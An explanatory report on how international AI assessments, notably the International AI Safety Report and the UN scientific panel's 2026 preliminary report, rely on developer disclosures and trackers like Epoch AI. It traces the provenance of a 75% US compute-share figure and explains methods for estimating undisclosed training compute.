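# How an international AI assessment depends on company disclosures and independent trackers

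## What an AI stocktake is and who supplies its data

An international AI assessment gathers findings about AI from researchers, companies and governments and organizes them for policymakers. It covers what AI systems can do, how widely people use them, what harm they cause and how well the safeguards work. A stocktake is an assessment repeated at regular intervals so that readers can compare each edition with the last.

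The best-known stocktake is in climate policy. Article 14 of the Paris Agreement, which opens the UN climate secretariat's *Compilation of mandates and provisions related to the Global stocktake* (UNFCCC, 2023), commits member states to assess their collective progress periodically. The states do not rank one another, and *COP28*, by the association Climate Chance, stresses that the exercise targets no single country. The London School of Economics' *What is the Global Stocktake?* lists three goals against which the states measure progress: keeping warming below 2°C and ideally 1.5°C, building resilience, and securing finance. Only the first goal is defined by a temperature, which makes it easier to check, because several scientific teams measure global temperature separately and anyone can compare their results with 1.5°C.

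No treaty sets a level of AI capability or harm that the world should stay under, and it is hard to see what the unit would be. A stocktake of AI therefore has to follow a set of indicators, such as each country's share of computing power, the proportion of people who use AI, or the number of reported accidents. Choosing them requires a judgement about what matters. The indicators can also move in different directions, and there is no headline figure to settle which movement counts for more. Many of them come from a single supplier, so there may be no other measurement to expose a mistake.

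### The two assessments that come closest

Governments set up the *International AI Safety Report* after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs a team of more than thirty writers, none of whom lists a large AI developer as an affiliation. They synthesise existing research on general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task) and make no policy recommendations. People nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations comment on the draft, as do companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but the writers have full discretion over the content. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, share the secretariat.

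The second assessment comes from the United Nations. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, with at most two from the same country or employer and none from the UN's staff. Each year they must give the Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, their term runs from 12 February 2026 and they come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. Under the resolution, the panel must also present each report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting set for Geneva in 2026.

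Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, so the two assessments share a leader. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large US technology company. Oweke, who earlier negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, adds that governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and left the panel to write its own procedures. Those procedures include the rules for selecting evidence and reviewing drafts, which directly affect how much a reader can trust a figure.

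Neither body can compel a company to supply data. Bengio's team has a mandate from a summit and works from published evidence. Under the resolution, the panel's task is to synthesise and analyse "existing research". The UN General Assembly requires disclosures only from candidates for the panel, who must declare their conflicts of interest. It requires none from companies, and mentions the private sector as a possible donor. Money for measurement is also limited, because the Secretary-General has to provide the panel's secretariat "within existing resources", supplemented by voluntary contributions.

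### Where the figures come from

Both assessments therefore depend on what others release. Their sources fall into five kinds, which differ mainly in who decides what is released.

When disclosure is voluntary, the company decides what to disclose. It usually does so in a system card, a document in which a developer describes a model and reports the safety tests run on it. OpenAI issued one for GPT-5, and Google calls its version for Gemini 3 Pro a "model card." Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside every reference that an AI company published or that mostly company employees wrote, so readers can see how much they rely on such sources. In their table of AI systems, eleven of the twelve references for language systems carry the asterisk. The exception is the reference for Apertus, a model from Swiss universities.

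Legal disclosure requirements take part of that decision away from the company. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the signatories of the accompanying code of practice. But an international assessment can use a report made to a regulator only once the regulator shares information from it. Bengio and colleagues also consider the practical value of the new transparency rules uncertain because the rules are so recent.

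An independent tracker is a body outside both governments and AI developers that compiles data on AI. Epoch AI is the main example in this report. An intergovernmental database, such as OECD.AI, holds similar data but is run by an organisation of states. Official statistics, such as those from Eurostat's survey of how many European businesses use AI, come from public statistical offices. These offices have long experience of sampling and can often require firms to answer, but they mostly ask about the use of AI and very little about how developers build it.

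### Epoch AI, the AI Index and OECD.AI

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation that began in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting facts about machine learning models, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director, Jaime Sevilla, describes its current work as open-source intelligence, which means piecing together publicly available information. It is funded by donations and commissions, including commissions from AI companies. Its datasets now cover models, chips, data centres, company finances, test scores and opinion polls. The staff use academic papers, press releases and news reports. For data centres, they also use satellite images and building permits.

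Epoch AI is best known for tracking training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It puts Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. When a developer publishes no figure, Epoch AI's staff estimate one and label the estimate by its uncertainty. They expect a "confident" entry to be right within a factor of 3 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 30, in either direction. A speculative entry of 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore mean anything from roughly 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷.

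A frontier model is generally one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) uses a criterion that is easier to measure, defining a frontier model as one that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released. A model can meet one definition but not the other, because developers increasingly improve results by letting a model use more computing power while it answers, and training compute does not include that.

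The AI Index is a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its ninth edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), has chapters on topics including research, technical performance, the economy, medicine, policy and public opinion. Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International lead the steering committee, whose members include people from Anthropic, Google, Salesforce and JPMorgan Chase. Much of the data comes from outside Stanford. Epoch AI supplies the figures on models, and other providers include the software platform GitHub, the job network LinkedIn, the labour-market firm Lightcast and the consultancy McKinsey. The editors acknowledge that organisations with a stake in AI's success produce much of the data in the field.

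The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an organisation of mostly wealthy states, launched its AI observatory, OECD.AI, in 2020. *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists the observatory's database of national AI policies, live charts on investment and research, and monitor of AI incidents. Commercial firms supply much of the data for the charts. The venture capital figures come from Preqin, a private company that tracks investment deals, according to the methodological note *Preqin data*. The Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia processes the data and the OECD analyses them. The skills charts start from what LinkedIn members write on their own profiles, as the note *LinkedIn data* explains, and LinkedIn's staff then sort more than 41,000 skills into 249 groups. These investment and skills figures therefore differ from official statistics, even though an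 intergovernmental organisation publishes them.

### What happens to a figure on the way

A figure's provenance is the chain of sources it passed through before it reached the assessment. For example, a chart in the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, gives the origin of the "notable" AI models of 2024 as 64.5% American, 24.2% Chinese and 12.3% from the rest of the world. The report took these numbers from the 2025 edition of the AI Index, which took them from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's staff had selected the models by hand.

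The three shares add up to 101%. Perhaps 12.3 is a slip for 11.3, or some models may be counted twice, since Stanford HAI assigns a model to every country in which one of its authors has an affiliation. The discrepancy is too small to cast doubt on the American lead, but a reader has to trace the figures back through their sources to find out which explanation is right.

The definition of "notable" is a larger problem. According to the chart's caption, a model can qualify with more than 1,000 citations. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the documentation of the database as of June 2026, sets the threshold at 5,000, while the database's front page still gives 1,000. Staff may also add a model at their discretion. Models also enter the database years after their release, so the total for a past year changes from one AI Index to the next. If an assessment's count of notable models changed between two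 editions, the change could easily come from the definition or the database.

Coverage is the share of the real total that a dataset contains. It can't be calculated for AI models because nobody knows how many exist, so Epoch AI describes its coverage in words. Its dataset contained 3,545 models in June 2026. It rates its coverage as most thorough for language and vision models since 2018, fair for those from 2010 to 2018, and sparse before that. Coverage is probably worse in more specialised fields such as audio generation. Stanford HAI warns that the dataset is not a complete count of AI models.

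Gaps in coverage distort an assessment most when they are not random. A common measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Stanford HAI finds that reported counts have stayed near one trillion for three years. The reported trend likely understates the growth in model size, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published counts for several of their largest recent models, and the missing values are probably among the highest.

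Figures that look separate may share a common-source error, which comes from the same underlying data. Suppose Epoch AI's staff overlooked a number of Chinese models because they were announced only in Chinese. The American share would then be too high in Epoch AI's database, in the AI Index and in the *International AI Safety Report*, and finding the same proportions in all three would provide only one piece of evidence. Similarly, the AI Index and OECD.AI both use LinkedIn data, so a country where few people have a LinkedIn profile may look short of AI skills in both. Nestor Maslej of the AI Index and Anson Ho of Epoch AI also helped write the *International AI Safety Report*. Their knowledge of the data's weaknesses probably helps the report use it better, but their involvement does not add an independent check.

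### What only the developers know

Some information never reaches an assessment because developers don't disclose it. Bengio and colleagues call this problem information asymmetries and treat it as one of the four main obstacles to managing AI risk. Developers know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up along the way and how the model did on internal tests, but outsiders often know none of this. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies can have legitimate reasons for not disclosing training data, such as protecting intellectual property or keeping a model secure. They add that withholding this information can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material, and that it keeps researchers from working out how the data affect a model's safety.

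Outsiders cannot get around the problem by building and studying a comparable model, because training a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues expect the largest training runs to pass $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing about 3.5-fold a year. Their chart of these costs plots Epoch AI's estimates. Leading companies also hold internal systems more capable than those they release, so an indicator based on released models lags behind the frontier by an unknown amount.

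Bengio and colleagues considered only evidence published before December 2025. They had solid observations for some risks, such as AI-generated media, but relied on laboratory studies, modelling and theory for others. Pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use, so a gap would remain even if companies disclosed them all. In their conclusion, they write that such gaps limit "what any current assessment can confidently claim". One such gap is that, for most of the risks they cover, systematic data on how often the harm occurs and how severe it is remain limited, so a stocktake has little to compare from one edition to the next.

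## The UN panel's 2026 report and its figure for American and Chinese computing power

The UN's scientific panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published findings by July. It prepared the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in one three-day meeting and more than sixty online meetings. The report's numbers come from other people's work, listed in 386 references. One of them is the split in AI computing power between the United States and China. Most of the method behind it is public, and a reader can trace the figure from the first web search to the panel's executive summary.

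### Where the panel's evidence comes from

The panel acknowledges that safety evidence is weak. It writes that the companies being evaluated largely design the evaluations, and that government experts mostly receive whatever test data the developers choose to share. AI has no equivalent of the outside testing that medicines and aircraft go through, so assurance that a model is safe "largely depends on developer goodwill". The panel cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, for this passage. Bengio also co-chairs the panel, so the two assessments are not independent sources for this point.

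Epoch AI supplied the data for three of the panel's charts. The first shows the best published scores on three hard tests. On one of them, FrontierMath, which tests mathematical reasoning, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The second chart shows how fast AI capabilities have grown. It sets Epoch AI's own index of roughly forty tests beside measurements by METR, an organisation that estimates the length of the software tasks AI agents can finish. The third shows capital spending and revenue at AI companies.

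The panel also relies on documents that companies wrote. Six consecutive entries in the reference list are by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and most of them set out when the company would consider a model too dangerous to release. A company is the best source on its own policy but a less reliable one on what its products can do, and the panel uses company documents for both. For its passage on Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds flaws in software, the panel cites an Anthropic announcement and a post by engineers at Mozilla, who had used the model on their Firefox browser. The panel also writes that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, but it cites only one company for this, in a blog post by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

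The number of users is less well supported. The United Nations panel says in its executive summary that over a billion people use conversational AI every week. For worldwide adoption, its economics chapter cites a "company communication" that OpenAI issued in February 2026 alongside a $110 billion funding round. The panel adds in a footnote that ChatGPT alone was approaching a billion weekly users, that several rivals report hundreds of millions, and that no provider publishes a comparable total across platforms. Adding the companies' counts together would count people who use two chatbots twice. A billion is still plausible, but a company that is raising money has an incentive to define a user generously, and the panel does not give the definition.

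The panel's reference list has no mark for company documents like the asterisk Bengio and colleagues use, so readers have to recognise these documents by their titles.

The United Nations panel cites the 2026 edition of the AI Index, which counts 59 notable models released in 2025 from the United States, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. These counts very probably come from Epoch AI, like the Index's other data on models. By these counts, the American share was 55% and the Chinese share 33%, compared with 64.5% and 24.2% for 2024 in the chart by Bengio and colleagues. China's share may well have grown that much in a year, but some of the change could come from revisions to the database.

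### How Pilz and colleagues counted supercomputers

The panel's figures for computing power, 75% for the United States and 15% for China, come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which Pilz, Sanders and colleagues published in April 2025. Konstantin Pilz was at Georgetown University, and his co-authors worked at Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper defines an AI supercomputer as a set of AI chips on a single campus that could support the training of large models. The system must also have had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system on the day it started up.

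The computing power a system needs to qualify therefore rises every year. It is usually measured in H100s, the Nvidia chips that made up most of the capacity in the dataset by mid-2024. The equivalent of about 35 H100s was enough in early 2019, but by March 2025 a system needed about 2,000.

To find the systems, Pilz and colleagues ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" (GPUs are the chips that do most AI work). They searched in successive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025, and also country by country. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted names and chip counts from the more than 20,000 web pages these searches returned. After merging duplicates, the researchers had about 2,500 possible systems, which they checked by hand. They also took systems from existing lists, and two analysts who read Chinese searched separately for systems in China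 and Hong Kong.

From the full dataset of 825 entries, Pilz and colleagues excluded 99 outside their definition, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might be spread over several sites, 15 that were too uncertain and 113 that were not yet running. They calculated the country shares from the remaining 470 systems. A system's performance is its number of chips multiplied by the manufacturer's advertised maximum speed per chip, in operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a format common in AI training. Real speeds are lower and depend on the network and the software. Systems built on Chinese chips may fall further short than others because their software is less mature.

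Nearly everything in the dataset is there because somebody chose to publicise it. Pilz and colleagues compared their total with estimates of chip production and sales, and concluded that the dataset covered between 10% and 20% of the world's capacity as of March 2025. Coverage varies widely. The dataset holds about 43% of Meta's chips, 5% of Google's H100s and none of Apple's chips. It includes between 20% and 37% of all the H100s Nvidia had made, but under 4% of the TPUs, which Google designs and was using only in its own data centres. It also includes about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China. For Amazon's cloud business, the paper's summary gives coverage of 10%, while its detailed table gives 0%.

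### Why the authors trust the country shares

Because of these gaps, Pilz and colleagues decline to publish shares by company or by type of chip. They do publish shares by country, and they believe that distribution is "broadly representative". Their main reason is a comparison with an estimate of China's total 16-bit computing power by IDC, a market research firm. The Chinese systems in the dataset came to 14% of IDC's total for 2020, 10% for 2023 and 20% for 2024, the same range as their estimate of the dataset's worldwide coverage. If they found Chinese systems about as often as they found others, China's share of the sample should be close to its real share.

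This check is sensible, but it tests only the Chinese half of the claim. Pilz and colleagues found no reliable total for any other country, so nothing comparable supports the American figure. The match is also loose, because coverage of China doubled in a single year.

Pilz and colleagues warn that adding one system can noticeably shift the distribution. The largest system in their dataset, Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, accounts for more than a fifth of the American total. Based on their published totals, the American share would have been about 70% and the Chinese share about 19% if the searches had missed Colossus. In the same data, China's share rises from about 20% in 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022, then falls to 15%. They are unsure whether the rise was real or a result of their low coverage.

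The choice of unit matters as well. Counted in 16-bit operations, the American systems in the dataset have almost five times the performance of the Chinese ones. Pilz and colleagues also convert the totals into H100-equivalents, which credit each chip with its speed in the least precise number format it supports. This favours newer chips, and the American lead grows to 850,000 against 110,000, or nearly eight to one. (The text of the paper has "almost 9 times", which doesn't follow from those two totals.)

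Outsiders can recheck the American entries but not the Chinese ones. The public version of the dataset omits the names of Chinese systems and rounds their values to one significant figure, so a system with 14,900 chips would appear as one with 10,000. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) explains that this protects the sources, after reports that Chinese organisations became less open when American think tanks wrote about them. Pilz and colleagues also withhold their method for finding Chinese systems, because websites cited in earlier reports had lost the relevant information or had begun to serve malware. The rounding probably did not affect the 15% figure, since Pilz and colleagues had the exact values. But a UN panel member who wanted to verify it would have had to ask Epoch AI for the full data, which it may share with trusted researchers.

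### How the wording changed

The figure describes a sample, but in several places it has been presented as a global figure, first by the people who produced it. Pilz and colleagues refer to "our dataset" in their abstract but to global performance in their conclusion. The dataset's web page, *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), also gives the American share as a share of global performance, a few lines below a notice that the dataset covers only 10–20% of that performance.

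| Place | Wording for the American share |
|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, abstract | "about 75% of total performance in our dataset" |
| Pilz and colleagues, conclusion | "approximately 75% of global AI supercomputer performance" |
| Pilz and colleagues, dataset web page | "about three-quarters of global GPU cluster performance" |
| United Nations, chapter on concentration | 75% of "the 500 largest-known private and public AI compute clusters" |
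| United Nations, executive summary | 75% "among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers" |
| United Nations, caption to the spending chart | "close to 75% of global artificial intelligence compute capacity" |

The body of the United Nations panel's report calls the systems the "largest-known", which partly acknowledges that the dataset is incomplete. Even that description is inaccurate, because the dataset's threshold for inclusion changed over time. It can include a 2019 machine with the computing power of 35 H100s and leave out a 2025 machine with the power of 900. The executive summary drops the word "known", so a policymaker who reads only the summary would reasonably assume that the list is complete. The phrase "top 500" could also be confused with the Top500, a much older ranking of supercomputers that scores machines on a different kind of arithmetic and to which China stopped submitting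 systems in 2022.

The summary also doesn't make clear that the figure measures location. In the body of the report, the United Nations panel writes that the computing power is located in the United States, but in the summary the panel writes that the country "accounts for" it. Pilz and colleagues caution that customers elsewhere can use many of these systems through cloud services, and that some systems have owners headquartered in another country. The figure is therefore a poor guide to who uses the machines.

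### The age of the figure

The panel dates the shares to 2025, but they describe March of that year, sixteen months before the report came out. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading systems was growing 2.5-fold a year. If total capacity grew at the same pace, it had more than tripled by July 2026, and about 70% of it had been added since their count. They warn that country shares may change dramatically.

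By then Epoch AI had stopped maintaining the dataset. The web page had no notice of this when Pilz and colleagues last updated it on 6 September 2025. At the top of a copy stored on 24 April 2026, Epoch AI calls the dataset deprecated and directs readers to a newer database. The change probably came between those two dates, so at least two months before the panel published. The panel cites a workshop version of the paper and doesn't mention the deprecation or the coverage.

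The estimate for March 2025 is as good as it was before the dataset was deprecated, but a stocktake needs the same measurement again next year. The newer database could not provide it at first. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the database began with 13 of the largest AI data centres in the United States, so it could not be used to calculate each country's share.

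### How far the true share could be from 75%

Suppose the dataset holds 15% of the world's capacity, the middle of the authors' range. The true American share is then a weighted average of the part they saw and the part they didn't:

true share = 0.15 × 75% + 0.85 × (American share of the unseen part)

The first term comes to 11.25 percentage points. The true American share would be 11% if none of the unseen capacity were in the United States and 96% if all of it were. Without assumptions about the unseen capacity, any share in that range is compatible with the sample, and China's share could be anywhere from 2% to 87%. If the United States has 60% of the unseen capacity, its true share is 62%. Its true share is 75% only if it has the same share of the unseen capacity as it has of the sample. Raising coverage to 20% would narrow the American range only slightly, to between 15% and 95%.

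Nobody would defend either end of that range, but the reasons have to come from outside the sample.

IDC's estimate gives a rough upper limit for China's share. The American systems in the dataset perform 9.1 × 10²⁰ operations per second. If they make up 75% of the sample and the sample covers 15% of the world total, that total is about 8 × 10²¹. IDC's figure for all of China at the end of 2024 is 7.25 × 10²⁰, or 9% of the total. China's share would be 6% if the sample covered 10% of the world total, and 12% if it covered 20%. So the true share may be somewhat below 15%, provided IDC did not miss much. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies smuggled in more than 100,000 AI chips in 2024, a small number compared with the 2.5 to 4.5 million H100s Nvidia had made by then.

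Pilz and colleagues also collected public claims about the chips that American companies own. The claims for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Apple and the cloud company CoreWeave add up to at least 1.55 million H100s or similar chips, and Google had more than 4 million TPUs as well. Together, these make up at least 42% of the researchers' highest estimate of the world's stock, 13.1 million chips. This minimum is crude because the chips differ greatly in speed and American companies keep some of them abroad, but it still makes a true share of 11% or 20% very hard to believe.

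Known gaps in the dataset could understate either country's share. Google's TPUs and the chips designed by Amazon, Microsoft and Meta for their own use are almost absent, and counting them would probably raise the American share. The dataset also omits the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market and of which about a million have been sold, according to public estimates. An H20 has roughly a seventh of the raw speed of an H100, so a million of them equal about 140,000 H100s. That is more than all the Chinese systems in the dataset combined, but only about 2% of the world's total. However, Pilz and colleagues note that the H20 can match the H100 on some of the work of answering users' requests, which depends more on memory than on raw speed. A measure based on that work would probably put China's share above 15%.

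As its own check, the United Nations panel notes beside the spending chart that the capital spending of five American companies is about three times that of the rest of the world combined, which it calls consistent with a share of 75%. This is separate evidence, because spending data do not depend on whether a supercomputer appeared in a Google search. But the spending is grouped by the companies' nationality, and these companies also build in other countries.

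If the American share were below half and China's were 12% or less, the rest of the world would have at least 38% of all capacity. It has 10% of the sample, so it would need about 43% of the capacity outside the sample, and nothing in the production or company figures suggests that. A true American share between 60% and 85% is much easier to defend. It is safe to report that the United States had by far the most AI computing power in March 2025. This source does not establish whether the share was two-thirds or four-fifths, so a finding of 70% in a later edition would not show a decline.

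### The criticism by Tucker, Dignum and colleagues

Within days of the report's publication, five researchers at the AI Policy Lab of Umeå University in Sweden objected to the panel's handling of evidence. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the panel cannot call developers' self-assessment a structural weakness and then rely on it without stating how it corrects for that weakness. They also object that the panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, publishes no declarations of members' interests, and presents a broad consensus although its task includes documenting disagreement. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating a panel, and the criticisms are not directed at the idea of having one.

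As examples of evidence produced by developers or people close to them, Tucker and colleagues cite benchmark scores and the estimate of how quickly the tasks AI agents can complete are getting longer. But METR, which is not a developer, makes that estimate, and Epoch AI compiled the benchmark scores, though OpenAI paid for the creation of the FrontierMath benchmark. Their criticism applies more strongly to the panel's evidence on the share of code that AI writes, ChatGPT's user numbers and Mythos's abilities, which comes largely or entirely from the company concerned.

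The panel's text supports a good defense of its reliance on developers' material. Its mandate limits it to existing research, so without that material it could have told governments very little about a model like Mythos, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners. Waiting for outsiders to study such models could also mean the evidence arrives too late to act on. The panel disclosed its reliance on developers as a weakness, listed seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, and told readers to treat headline figures on AI deployment with caution because companies exaggerate. It had three months to produce the report, which it describes as a baseline for wider consultation with outside experts.

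That is a fair defence of using developers' evidence, but it does not answer the demand for a correction, because a general warning in one chapter does little to help readers judge a specific number in another. The panel could have used the same asterisk as Bengio and colleagues with almost no effort.

The computing figure suggests that the problem extends beyond developers assessing themselves, since Pilz and colleagues are not developers. They print their coverage estimate directly beneath their charts of country shares, but the panel left it out. One of Tucker and colleagues' five proposals is that the panel attach calibrated statements of uncertainty to its findings. Here, it could have said in one sentence that of the AI computing power researchers could identify in March 2025, perhaps 10–20% of the world's total, about 75% was in the United States and 15% in China.

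## Estimating the training compute of models whose makers do not disclose it

Pilz and colleagues counted machines, but training compute measures the computation used to train one model, which outsiders cannot count directly. The developers of most leading models don't publish a figure, so the indicator depends on Epoch AI's estimates, which range from nearly exact to little more than informed guesses.

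Training compute is a popular indicator because models that took more of it tend to score better on tests. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) describes it as a useful proxy for capabilities. Training compute also stays informative after the best models reach full marks on a test and their scores no longer differ. Regulators use it too, as in the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for identifying general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks".

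### When developers stopped publishing the figure

Before 2023, a researcher could usually look up a model's training compute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper, has a table of the parameters, training tokens (the word fragments a model learns from) and compute of the main language models of the time. The table lists OpenAI's GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens and 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Google's PaLM, the largest model in the paper, used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times as much.

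OpenAI broke with this practice in March 2023 with its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which omits the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. The report cites competition and the safety implications of large models as the reasons. OpenAI had the compute figure, since the report also describes how the company predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, some trained with less than a ten-thousandth of its compute, and plots the results against training compute. OpenAI scaled the axis so that GPT-4 equals 1, which hides the actual number.

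The competitive reason is easy to believe, since rivals could estimate the budget fairly well from a compute total. The safety reason seems stronger for withholding the training method than for withholding a single total, which would help nobody build the model. OpenAI also wrote that it planned to share further details with third parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

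Other leading developers now withhold the same information. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, finds that the documentation has also become more scattered, with system cards, launch posts and product pages replacing one long paper. The US government has also rescinded a rule on reporting large training runs.

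The AI Index reports that training compute has kept rising. The most reliable way to estimate it starts from parameter counts and dataset sizes, which the companies withhold, so the Index's claim that training compute "can be estimated independently" is only partly true. A few pages later, the Index cautions that the recent comparison between American and Chinese training compute "cannot be fully substantiated".

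### Counting the operations

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, Epoch AI uses a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A language model performs two operations per parameter to process one token, a multiplication and an addition. Training also requires a backward pass through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Total training compute is therefore about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data, multiplied by the number of passes if the developer goes through the data more than once. For GPT-3, this formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations, within 1% of the published figure.

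Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, gives the same figure for training compute, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta's staff may well have used the same formula, so the match may not be an independent check on the estimate.

Epoch AI's staff prefer this method when they have the inputs, since it requires no guess about how efficiently the chips ran. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should include only those active parameters. It is harder to decide which stages of training to include. *Limite 1B* (2026), a paper by the developers of a small language model, charts that model's compute against that of rival models. It leaves out the developers' own use of reinforcement learning, a late stage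 in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces what worked, and it counts only one stage of training for two of the rivals. An appendix explains these choices, but a reader who saw only the chart would think the points were comparable.

### Counting the chips

If the size or the data is secret, an outsider can start from the hardware:

operations ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

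Utilisation is the fraction of the peak speed that the chips actually reach. Epoch AI puts it at 30–50% for most large training runs, because chips lose time waiting for memory and for each other. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second (roughly that of an H100), at 35% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

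An outsider who knows how many chips were used to train a model may have only a rough idea of their utilisation and how long training lasted. For the same number of chips, 25% utilisation over 60 days gives an estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while 45% over 120 days gives 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 3.6 times as much.

Two other unknowns are the number format and the length of the training run. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and Epoch AI counts both kinds of operation equally, so a developer that switches to 8-bit can roughly double its total on the same hardware. The length of the run is hard to guess from older models because the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

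GPT-4 is an example of how such estimates are made. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained the model on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100. At full speed, those chips would have performed about 7 × 10²⁵ operations in 95 days. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵, which implies a utilisation of about 30%. That is an ordinary value, but the calculation depends on the leaked data being accurate.

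### Working back from test scores

Outsiders know neither the size of some models nor the hardware used to train them. Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of several of these models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, from their test scores. Epoch's staff collect scores on a range of tests for models whose compute they know, and for each test they fit an S-shaped curve that relates score to compute. They then use each curve to estimate the compute that corresponds to the other model's score, and take the median across the tests. Developers get more out of the same compute every year, so the staff fit the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

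They tested the method on models whose training compute is known, hiding each model in turn and estimating its compute from the others. On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The largest error they list is for DeepSeek-v2, a Chinese model, which was estimated at 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP but took 1.0 × 10²⁴. In two of the seven listed comparisons, the estimate and the known figure are on opposite sides of the EU's threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below it, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

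All seven comparisons involve models that anyone can download, since those are the ones with known compute. Epoch AI's staff use the method on closed models, which the public can reach only through the developer's service. If OpenAI or Google gets better scores from a given amount of compute than Alibaba does, the estimates for that developer's closed models will be too high, and the comparisons could not have revealed the error. The staff decided against using the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro for a similar reason. Google released it later than the other models, so an estimate based on its score would have been too high.

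Estimates based on scores can also be too low, because a large model that performs poorly can score the same as a smaller one that performs normally. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 to a cool reception, has an entry of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that seems to come from its scores. Epoch AI's later article *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of GPT-4.5's main training stage at around $200 million and that of xAI's Grok 4, a run of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at around $500 million. At the same price per operation, GPT-4.5 would have taken about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the figure in the entry, though both cost figures are rough.

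Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models' scores also depend on how much computing power they use while answering, so the old curves no longer apply. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, was an early example, and most leading models are now reasoning models.

### Confidence grades and the list of large models

Epoch AI's confidence grades stand for 90% confidence intervals. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 31. If the staff have judged well, the true value should fall outside the range for about one entry in ten.

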